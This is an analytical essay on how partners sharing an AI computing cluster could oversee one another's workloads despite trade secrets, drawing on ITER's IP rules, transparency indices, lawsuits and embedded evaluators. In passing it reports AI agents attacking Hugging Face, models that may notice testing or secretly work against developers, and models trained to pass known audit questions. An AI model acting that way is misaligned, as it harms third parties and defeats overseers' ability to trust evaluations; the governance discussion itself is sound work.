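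This design has the strongest internal oversight of the three. An independent board would audit the laboratory on strategic matters, without interference from management, and publish part of its findings. A separate board of experts would check that the laboratory followed its own safety and security rules. But both boards would look mainly at the laboratory's programmes, and CFG does not explain how they would check what a company ran on rented chips.

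### ITER's rules applied to partners A, B and C

Suppose A, B and C adopt ITER's Annex with "AI" in place of "fusion". They give half of their 100,000 chips to a joint assistant and keep the rest for their own jobs. The oversight body takes the place of the ITER Organization. B, which owns a commercial AI company, brings a secret training recipe to the joint work.

While working on the assistant, B's engineers discover how to cut the cost of training by a fifth. The discovery is generated property, so B must tell A and C about it, let them use it free of charge for public research and offer them a commercial licence. B therefore has a reason to keep its best engineers off the joint project, or to have them pretend to discover the method a few weeks later on B's private chips. Fusion for Energy's 24-month rule would help because B would have to prove that its private team had worked independently,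 probably by showing someone its research records.

B's original recipe is a background secret. The oversight body may see as much of the recipe as it needs to run the joint system, but B owes A and C only its best efforts to grant them a licence or supply the finished product. B could meet this obligation by running a model on its own chips and selling them access, without giving them the weights. A customer who buys a magnet can measure its field, but A and C could put thousands of questions to B's model and still miss a bias that appears only in a rare situation.

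Background and generated property are also harder to separate in AI. If B contributes a finished model and the partners train it further, the new weights are a joint result, but anyone who receives them also receives most of B's original model. A cable company, by contrast, can sell its cable without giving away the process that made it. The partners could avoid this problem by training a model from scratch or starting from one whose weights are already public.

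The Annex would give A and C almost nothing for the half of the cluster that runs private jobs. Its duties cover what members create in carrying out the joint project, which doesn't include B's private model. The partners could extend the duties to everything on the cluster, but B would then have to license every model it trained there to its competitors, and it would take its commercial work elsewhere.

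The partners would do better to leave ownership unchanged and change what the oversight body may do with secrets. ITER's list of permitted purposes already includes safety and quality control where regulators require it. The partners could add another purpose, checking that each workload matches its declaration, and let the body tell everyone the result. They would need to agree on limits to what inspectors look at, as in managed access.

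The partners could also borrow the rule that undeclared background counts as a project result. Any undeclared model trained on the cluster would then belong to all three partners. If A and C found one that B had hidden, they would receive its weights. How well this deters B depends on how likely they are to find the model. Suppose it is worth $50 million to B while only B has it, and nothing once A and C have it too. With a 10% chance of discovery, B's expected loss from hiding it is $5 million. B would still hide the model if it expected to lose more than that by declaring it, for example by revealing its plans to competitors.

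ITER's procedure for disputes would be too slow, because mediation can take 90 days from the request, long enough for B to finish a large training run. The oversight body would need the power to pause a disputed job within hours. The partners should also be wary of copying Article 20 in full, because it exempts members from any transfer that would break their own export-control laws. Each state writes its own, so B's government could pass a law that excused B from sharing.

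### Sharing before there is anything to sell

ITER's members have no fusion product to sell yet, so they give up little when they share their research results. AI companies already compete for customers, and a new training method can be worth money within weeks. On this view, ITER's example is of little use to a group of partners that includes a commercial AI company.

The Annex supports the objection, because the closer knowledge is to a market, the less ITER's members have to share. Members share most freely in public research, where nobody expects to earn anything. Owners may charge for knowledge used in commercial fusion. The Annex most carefully protects the suppliers' secret manufacturing methods, which were already valuable when the members signed the Agreement.

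But private companies are now trying to build fusion power plants. Investment in them has reached €13 billion, according to a Fusion for Energy headline listed in the Institute for Plasma Research's *FYI Fusion* (2025). If ITER's sharing depended on the lack of a market, this growth should be straining it.

So far ITER has responded by offering companies more. Science|Business reported from a meeting with the industry that ITER wants to open its databases and design history to private fusion firms and arrange exchanges between their engineers and its own. ITER had expected to finish the reactor before passing on the knowledge, but delays have ended that expectation, according to Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026), which is based on a discussion with ITER staff.

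This is only weak evidence that competitors will share, because the ITER Organization does not compete with the companies it helps. Knowledge flows mostly from a public project to private firms, and a firm that takes no ITER contract has no duty under the Annex to give anything back. According to Science|Business, some firms doubted they had much to learn from ITER. If they were right, ITER may be giving away little of commercial value. Private money also now lets companies avoid the Annex by making their most valuable discoveries outside the project and keeping them.

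The separation between members and outsiders has held up better. Science|Business reported that companies based wholly in the United Kingdom, which is not a member, would not receive all of ITER's knowledge. Fusion for Energy wants its suppliers to make money from what they learn. Under one type of contract, described in its *Presentation of the model F4E pre-commercial procurement contract*, it may take over a result if the company has shown no interest for four years in exploiting it, so that others can use it. Neither case tests the hardest duty in the Annex, which will be tested when a company with a fusion plant to sell has to license an ITER invention to a direct competitor from another member.

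AI partners could try to recreate ITER's early conditions by sharing only work that is some distance from the market, as competing chipmakers have done at imec, a Belgian research centre. Abecassis and colleagues similarly propose joint pretraining, with companies building their own products on top. This would suit mid-sized economies with no leading AI company to protect. It would suit B less well, because companies compete on pretraining too, and B would probably contribute only what it could lose without much harm.

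## The case that commercial secrecy would leave oversight empty

Sceptics expect B to treat oversight as it would treat joint research, and to show its partners only what it can afford to lose. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. A workload reveals methods that are worth money to a competitor.
2. Nobody can undo a disclosure. Once A's engineers have read B's training recipe, no court can make them forget it.
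3. Each partner therefore protects itself. It asks for exemptions, declares as little as the rules allow, or moves its sensitive work to other machines.
4. The oversight body sees only the jobs that nobody minds showing.

This could happen without any partner acting in bad faith. Suppose B plans a training job of 30,000 chips for 60 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. At the assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the job would cost $108 million on rented machines. If the shared cluster is a quarter cheaper, B saves $27 million by staying. Suppose also that B's training recipe gives it a lead worth $200 million, which it would lose if A learned the recipe, and that nothing leaks from rented machines. B then does better to leave if it thinks the chance of a leak through the partners or inspectors is above 13.5%. If the lead were worth $20 million, B would stay even if it thought a leak was certain.

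So the jobs with the most valuable methods leave the shared cluster first. These are probably the runs for B's most capable models, which A and C have the most reason to watch. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, similarly shifted from working on its members' own manufacturing methods to working with their suppliers.

Exemptions can also make it harder to tell which jobs hide something. Suppose one job in 20 hides something the other partners would object to, and its owner always claims commercial secrecy. If honest owners never made that claim, it would identify the job. But if the owners of 80% of the honest jobs also claim secrecy, only about 6% of the exempt jobs hide something, compared with 5% of all jobs, so A and C learn almost nothing from the claim. If only 10% of the honest jobs were exempt, the figure would be about 34%, and inspectors would have reason to focus on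 the exempt jobs. The harm therefore depends heavily on how many honest jobs really need secrecy.

### What AI developers withhold

AI developers used to publish far more than they do now. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mix of its training data and the amount of computing used to train it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave none of this for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

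*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how many of 100 items of information they disclose publicly about how they build, release and monitor their main models. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

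| Share of points earned in 2025 | Average of 13 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired its training data | 31% | 8% | 25% | 100% |
| Size and contents of the data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Computing | 26% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Basic facts about the model | 38% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Protections for those who use or build on the model | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

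The companies' disclosures are close to what the sceptics predict. All 13 companies publish their terms of use and say what customers may not do with the model. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, say how much computing the final training run took. The developers of the models that probably used the most computing reveal the least about it. About half of the companies describe the stages and objectives of training, fewer than in earlier years. Only IBM has released code that others can use to train its model.

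Companies have also become less willing to answer questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025.

These scores measure only public openness. A company that hides its computing from the public may still show it to inspectors, as Anthropic showed METR much that it would not let METR publish. Companies also have motives for secrecy other than competition. Copyright owners have sued several developers over their training data, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one of these cases. A developer facing such a suit has a reason to hide its data from everyone, including an oversight body, because a court might demand that body's files.

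### Why the law rewards secrecy

A patent owner publishes an invention and in return can stop others from using it, usually for up to 20 years. Trade secrets are not registered, and their protection has no fixed term. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, but only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same test.

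Reasonable measures include passwords, limits on who can open a file, and confidentiality agreements with employees and suppliers. If B lets A's engineers read its training code without such an agreement, it may lose its legal claim against A and against anyone who gets the code later. If B sues a former employee in an unrelated case for taking the recipe, the employee's lawyers can argue that B had shown it around the cluster and never treated it as secret. B's lawyers will therefore press for restrictions even on material its engineers would be happy to share.

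The law doesn't forbid sharing, however. An owner who discloses a secret under a duty of confidence keeps the protection, which is why ITER's suppliers can hand over marked files. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled on pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The company had a property interest in data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, and the government might owe it compensation for disclosing them. It had no such claim for data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. Partners in a cluster would therefore be wise to agree on who may see what before the first job runs.

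Trade secret law also does not protect an owner against someone who discovers the secret independently or works it out from a product or from lawfully obtained information. This matters for workload declarations, because if A is entitled to read the register of jobs and calculates the size of B's model from it, A has probably stolen nothing. B could protect itself only with a contract that limits how A may use the register.

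#### xAI's lawsuits

Judging by recent cases, companies have little reason to rely on the courts after a leak. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had intended to join OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they left for jobs there.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), xAI had pointed instead to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time.

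Lin dismissed the amended complaint with prejudice in June, so xAI cannot file it again, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

Neither ruling settled whether anyone took xAI's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing in the separate case against him, according to Konduparty (2026), and also faces a criminal investigation. The lawyer Sarah Tishler says in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* that his answers in the civil case could help the prosecutors, but if he stays silent, xAI could ask the court to hold that against him.

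When an employee takes a company's methods to a competitor, the company may therefore have a claim against the employee but none against the competitor. The same would hold in a shared cluster. Suppose an inspector reads B's recipe, resigns and joins A's AI company. B could sue the inspector, who could not repay $200 million. To win against A, B would need evidence that A had encouraged the inspector to break confidence, but A's managers could have learned a lot just by asking about past work. The sceptics are right that B is safer if the inspector never sees the recipe.

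### How public overseers have fared

Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, warned in an essay on whether AI needs its own CERN that a public body for safety research would probably not control the most capable AI systems, so it would depend on what companies chose to tell it about their data, designs and engineering. Even if companies published their safety findings, they would do so after a delay. To test a model properly, the body might need a copy, and sharing one could hurt the company's business and let the model spread before testing was finished.

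The European Union met a delay of this kind in 2026. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a model with a striking ability to find weaknesses in computer systems, to a limited number of approved partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted to test the model but did not get access until September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations lasted five months. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months before granting it, and that the agency still could not use a newer version, 5.1, when it gained access to Mythos 5.

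In five months, B could complete two 60-day training runs and be halfway through a third. ENISA also asked for less than an oversight body would need, since it wanted to use a finished model, not to see how Anthropic had trained it.

The case is weak evidence about trade secrets, though. The publicly known worry was Mythos 5's skill at hacking (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). At least one of Anthropic's competitors also managed to provide access sooner, since OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The case is better evidence that an overseer with no agreed right of access can wait a long time, whatever the reason.

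Co-owners of a cluster start from a stronger position than ENISA did, because they can make access a condition of using the machine and write deadlines into the founding contract. Chatham House mentions the aerospace industry, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements. The partners could impose a similar duty on themselves without waiting for a law, but they would have to enforce it even when B threatened to take its work elsewhere.

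#### Is a "CERN for AI" a distraction?

Some people who work on AI risk go further and call a "CERN for AI" a distraction. They argue that the version that would help safety most would merge the leading companies into one project and pause their race. But the companies compete too fiercely to accept that, and they would have to open their methods to one another. The version governments are likely to fund is a new laboratory, which would run two or three generations behind the leaders. On this view, safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which another research centre would not provide.

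These critics prefer a treaty that forbids the most dangerous uses of AI, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But that inspectorate would face the same trade secrets, because it would have to examine the same code, data and weights, in companies that had not agreed to share a cluster. It would have the advantage of legal force, if governments were prepared to use it.

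The criticism is persuasive against anyone who proposes a shared cluster as the main answer to dangerous AI. The leading companies have their own machines, and if the sceptics are right about secrecy, the cluster will mostly host work that its owners consider harmless. The criticism is weaker against partners who want a cluster for economic reasons and then need to know what the others do with it.

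The critics may also overstate how far behind a new laboratory must be. It could start from models whose weights anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts these about four months behind the best closed models in September 2026. But keeping up afterwards would take far more money than EFAI has.

### How much a secret is worth, and for how long

A secret is worth what its owner would lose if competitors learned it today rather than later, when they would have found it anyway. B's discovery cuts the cost of training by a fifth, which saves B $21.6 million on its $108 million job. B keeps this saving even if A learns the method. It loses only its advantage over A, for the time A would otherwise have spent without the method.

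The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long such an advantage lasts. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software and may have reason to favour a small estimate, calculated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's measurements, close to Epoch AI's average of about four. During that lag, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. Developers of open-weight models also seem to follow the leaders without access to their methods, and they keep their own methods secret. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

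However, the gap measures a lead, and an individual secret can outlast that lead. Competitors can catch up without learning how the leader did it, for example by buying more chips or training on the answers of the leader's model.

In at least one well-known case, a company rediscovered a competitor's training method almost independently. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method largely to itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and described the reinforcement learning used to train it. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so R1 may not have been wholly independent. Either way, OpenAI's lead was short. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI's preview, and Alibaba and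 Google released early reasoning models before the end of that year.

Estimates of progress in algorithms point to a similar span. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate the whole field cuts the cost by a fifth in

8 × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 2.6 months.

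B's discovery is therefore worth about eleven weeks of ordinary progress. The researchers' range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, puts that figure between seven weeks and four and a half months. Some of the gains in their data came from published research, which spreads faster than a secret would, and a very unusual idea could last much longer than the average one.

Employees can also take secrets to other companies. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. After Lin's ruling, a new employer there can also ask about past work with some confidence. If 50 engineers use a method every day, it is likely to reach other companies in some form when a few of them change jobs. B might keep the exact settings of its recipe secret for years, but probably not the main idea.

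This weakens the sceptics' case less than it seems to. If a secret lasts four months, a leak in the first week destroys almost all its value to B, and oversight is most useful in those early weeks, while the job is still running. A leading company also stays ahead by continually finding new methods, so it always has a new secret to protect.

Delaying disclosure helps because secrets lose their value quickly. Suppose B's $200 million lead shrinks evenly to nothing over four months, and A and C see the details of the job only after three. A leak would then put only $50 million at risk. B would stay on the shared cluster unless it thought a leak was more than 54% likely, compared with 13.5% if its partners saw the details at once. The 60-day job would end before A and C saw the details, so they could not stop it, but they could find out what it was and act on what they learned. To stop a job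 in time, they would need someone to look earlier on their behalf.

### When companies publish anyway

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as "rare transparency", and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage.

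The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Outsiders now have much better evidence about whether AI progress is speeding up, and OpenAI did not have to reveal any code to provide it.

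A competitor can learn from the same curve that OpenAI has found something that works, and roughly when, but not what it is. Figures like these, which describe a job's outcome but not its method, might allow a good deal of oversight. But outsiders cannot repeat this measurement, because OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own private code. A low loss also does not show whether a model secretly favours its maker.

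IBM has disclosed much more, scoring 95 out of 100 on the transparency index and earning every point for data and computing. It even reported that one of its Granite models cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for experiments to find good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for later training. Few competitors would pay much to learn the secrets of a $10 million model, so IBM is a poor guide to how a company with a $108 million training run would behave.

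Still, IBM's customers may be part of the explanation. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other inputs used to build a model. A business that builds on a model wants to know where the data came from, because it may share any legal trouble the data cause. A and C would have similar reasons to ask B where its data came from, and more leverage over B than most customers have over a supplier.

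Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends more on how much each company cares about it than on industry-wide pressures, which suggests that competition does not force every company into secrecy. But a company's priorities can change. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in one year, and OpenAI could stop publishing its loss curve if it became embarrassing or too useful to others. If partners relied on B's goodwill to see its work, they would lose that access when B had a breakthrough to hide.

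### Secrets that would remain without profit

Even if the three partners were ministries with nothing to sell, they would keep some information from one another, because attackers could use it, just as competitors could.

| Information | What a competitor could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sell the model without paying to train it | Remove its safeguards and misuse it |
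| Training recipe | Train a similar model more cheaply | Train a dangerous model, given enough chips |
| Training data | Copy the most expensive parts | Expose private information in them |
| Chips and hours used by a job | Estimate the size of the model | Very little |
| Details of a successful hacking test | Improve its own tests | Repeat the attack |
| The cluster's defences | Very little | Plan a break-in |

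Partners can address commercial worries by delaying disclosure until the secret has lost most of its value, paying the owner for it, or showing it only to people who do not compete with the owner. Security worries are harder to address. If a ministry pays for a list of the cluster's weak points, the list is no safer, and an inspector with no commercial interests can still have a laptop stolen. Delay helps only if somebody repairs the weakness in the meantime. The partners therefore need to show these secrets to as few people as possible and vet them carefully, and those people may have to work on site.

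Companies often cite both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* uses both in one sentence to justify withholding everything from the model's size to its training method, and a reader cannot tell which reason applies to which detail. The two reasons were also almost impossible to separate when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it could help other developers move faster. A faster competitor is bad for Anthropic's business, and it may also be bad for safety if it leads everyone to hurry.

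B could exploit this confusion by calling its whole training job security-sensitive. If it cited profits instead, the partners could reply that inspectors are not competitors. The partners could make this harder by requiring a separate reason for each item that B withholds. B will have a security reason to guard its weights for as long as the model is dangerous, but its commercial reason for hiding how many chips a job used will be weak within a few months.

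## The case for checking workloads without seeing secrets

A and C can find out who uses the cluster, how many chips they use and whether anything undeclared is running, without reading B's code, data or weights. Only finding out a job's purpose may require looking inside it, and the partners can send an inspector to do that. People who hold this position agree with the sceptics that competitors will not show one another their methods, but deny that oversight requires it.

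### A ladder of disclosure

A partner can disclose its workloads at different levels, from only how much electricity and chip time it uses to the model itself. Each further level lets an overseer detect more kinds of misuse, but also lets a competitor learn more.

| What a partner discloses | Misuse this could reveal | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total power and chip-hours | Using more than its share | How busy it is |
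| 2. Size, length and owner of each job | A large job that nobody declared | The rough size of a new model and its likely launch date |
| 3. Whether each job is training or inference | Training disguised as a service to users | How it divides its chips between research and customers |
| 4. Declared purpose and test results | A model that behaves differently from its description | Its next product, with strengths and weaknesses |
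| 5. Code and data | Biased training data, or training for attacks | The training recipe |
| 6. Weights | A hidden objective that ordinary tests miss | Everything needed to run the model |

Electricity is the easiest thing to measure, but it reveals little about small jobs. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the example cluster draws 140 megawatts at full load. B's 1,000 hidden chips account for 1.4 megawatts of that, and ordinary work could vary the load by more. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be difficult to tell from power use what chips are doing if a state is trying to disguise their work. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the power pattern of each known type of job and compare later jobs with it.

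Some jobs involve both training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well, which is training. B could honestly give such a job either label, so the partners would have to agree beforehand on which to use.

Test results are better evidence of a job's purpose, but outsiders have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses problems that arise earlier, while the developer is already using the model internally. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, also warns that models may notice when someone is testing them.

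Partners might want to question one another's models directly, as customers do. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even this access can let someone infer a model's design, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper model on its answers. B already runs that risk with any product it sells to the public, but it would be safer if only the oversight body questioned its unreleased models.

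#### What job sizes and dates give away

Suppose A trains an assistant on its 40,000 chips for 75 days, which takes about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. C does not know how much text A used, but might guess between 20 and 100 tokens per weight. C can then estimate the size of the model:

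number of weights ≈ √(operations ÷ (6 × tokens per weight))

This gives about 930 billion weights at 20 tokens per weight and 420 billion at 100. The estimate is rough, and if the model uses only some of its weights at a time, the estimate covers only those in use. But C can still use it to judge roughly what the model will cost to run, and therefore the lowest price A can charge.

The dates could be just as valuable. If A's big job ends in mid-October, hundreds of short test jobs follow, and A reserves 10,000 chips for inference from 1 December, C can expect a new product in December and cut its own prices in November. So even the lower steps of the ladder reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes information about computing in the commercially sensitive information that the company cannot publish.

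If the oversight body instead told C each quarter only that A had kept to its 40,000 chips, C would know only that A's largest training run took at most 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

### A's training run and B's service to users

Partner A declares its 75-day job as training for a public-service assistant. The oversight body sees the exact schedule, compares it with the cluster's records and tests the finished assistant. If the tests show signs of bias, inspectors can ask for samples of the training data.

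B runs a chatbot for its customers on 12,000 chips. A customer who used it to build attacks like those on Firefox would not stand out in B's total chip-hours. Hourly figures would hardly help find the attacker either, but they could show C where B's customers live, because use rises when they start work.

The overseers would have to look at customers' requests to find such an attack, and B cannot agree to that on its customers' behalf. In the European Union, B would need a legal basis to show customers' conversations to inspectors.

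The oversight body can check a good deal before it reads any conversations. Inspectors can pose as customers and ask the chatbot to help with an attack. They can also check how many requests B's filters blocked and how many accounts B closed. If they have a specific reason to suspect an account, they could ask B for the relevant conversations with names removed, and go further only if the suspicion holds up.

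| | What C sees | What the oversight body sees |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for A's training run | A stayed within 40,000 chips | Exact size and dates of the job |
| Purpose of A's run | "Assistant for public services" | The training plan, with samples of data if needed |
| Tests of A's assistant | Which tests it passed or failed | The assistant's full answers |
| Computing for B's chatbot | B stayed within 35,000 chips | Hourly use |
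| Misuse by B's customers | Number of confirmed cases | Totals, and single conversations where there is cause |

C has to trust the inspectors' judgement here, but it could reduce the risk by insisting on the right to a second check by different inspectors, whom A would also have to accept.

### Who could stand between the partners

Partners could staff a joint inspectorate themselves. In *Part III* of a study of security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a similar arrangement for the factories that would make the hardware, with one person from each major bloc on site at all times. On the cluster, inspectors from B and C could examine A's job together, and neither could hide a finding from the other. But both might later return to employers that compete with A.

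The partners could instead hire outsiders, as competing AI companies already have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The study was a month-long pilot, so it is modest evidence that four rivals will trust the same outsider.

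An outsider who holds the secrets of several companies is also worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

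A neutral company that operates the cluster would be well placed to oversee the lower steps of the ladder. It already has to know who is using which chips to run the cluster, so the partners would reveal nothing extra. It should not compete with the partners, unlike SpaceX, which competes with the AI companies that rent its chips. Even a neutral operator might hesitate to report its largest customer for fear of losing it, unless the contract required it to.

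#### Software that returns only a verdict

The partners could let software examine a job and return only "complies" or "does not comply". Each answer reveals very little, but a partner could learn a lot by combining several. If A may ask whether B's job uses more than 17,000 chips, then more than 26,000, and so on, A needs only six answers to find the job's size to within 1,000 chips. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 cases, and there are only 35 possible 1,000-chip ranges. The partners would need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them.

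They also need to trust whoever builds the system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor that does the same checks, and the device would lock itself if the two results differed. A hidden flaw in A's processor would then not be enough to fool B. Two processors would add more overhead than one, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase from 5% to 10%, for example, would be acceptable.

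Reaching a verdict also requires a rule that a job clearly either follows or breaks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not yet make standardised claims about safety that anyone could verify or falsify. "B used at most 35,000 chips" is a claim of that sort, unlike "A's assistant is safe".

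Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For instance, A could claim that its assistant recommends A's firms no more often than otherwise identical firms from B and C. Inspectors could ask the assistant the same question thousands of times, changing only the firm's country, and software could report whether the difference in recommendation rates stayed below an agreed limit.

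For questions that need more judgement, Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI system, trusted by both sides, that would study the secret material and report only its conclusion. They say this depends on favourable developments in AI. Until then, the partners would do best to let the operator count chips, use software to check precise claims, and keep inspectors for the rest.

### Why privacy can make an audit possible

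The oversight body has to keep its test questions secret from A, which also wants to keep its weights secret from the body. If A sees the questions before the test, it can train its assistant to answer them fairly and leave it biased on everything else.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do both with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. A loads its weights and the oversight body loads its questions. Neither can read the other's data, and only the result leaves the environment. The two sides can also use attestation to check that the model A tested is the one it later put into service.

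Without privacy of this kind, A might refuse the test, or the body might have to run one that A could prepare for. Privacy also gives B less reason to leave the cluster. B left when it put the chance of a leak above 13.5%. If inspectors can test B's model without holding a copy, the chance of a leak falls, and B can accept more tests before it reaches that limit. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and they stress that nobody yet knows how to test for many important properties of a model.

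The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed almost the opposite. Its *Plan A* is an arms-control deal in which the United States and China would let each other see nearly all their AI research. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code or model designs, and could run any experiment that another researcher could run. If either side disliked what it saw, the two would discuss a ban.

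The advantage of this plan is that nobody has to know in advance what is dangerous. A private test checks only for the dangers its designers thought of, and they may not think of a new one until somebody has seen it. Two governments that fear a catastrophe might accept the drawbacks of full openness for that reason. But B would be giving its recipe to its competitors, so it would probably take its valuable work elsewhere.

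### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outsiders to see more than any software would show them, but not to pass on the secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development at the frontier.

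Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea.

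One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigation of the incident shows how little a visitor may learn. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

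METR had more time at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen staff interviews, and studied internal data, including figures on training compute.

This access let METR reach an independent judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, which had also read a private version of the risk report, found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned of that doubt without competitors getting the data behind it. A and C would want the same kind of disclosure from inspectors who had studied B's work.

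Whether the evaluators are independent enough is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only the authority Anthropic gives it. METR had acknowledged the social ties. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had even more control under an older arrangement. It could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing.

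Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which means a company under evaluation would provide much of the money. Partners in a cluster could avoid this more easily by each paying for the oversight body in proportion to their shares, and by agreeing that no single partner may cut the body's budget, dismiss its staff or end its access.

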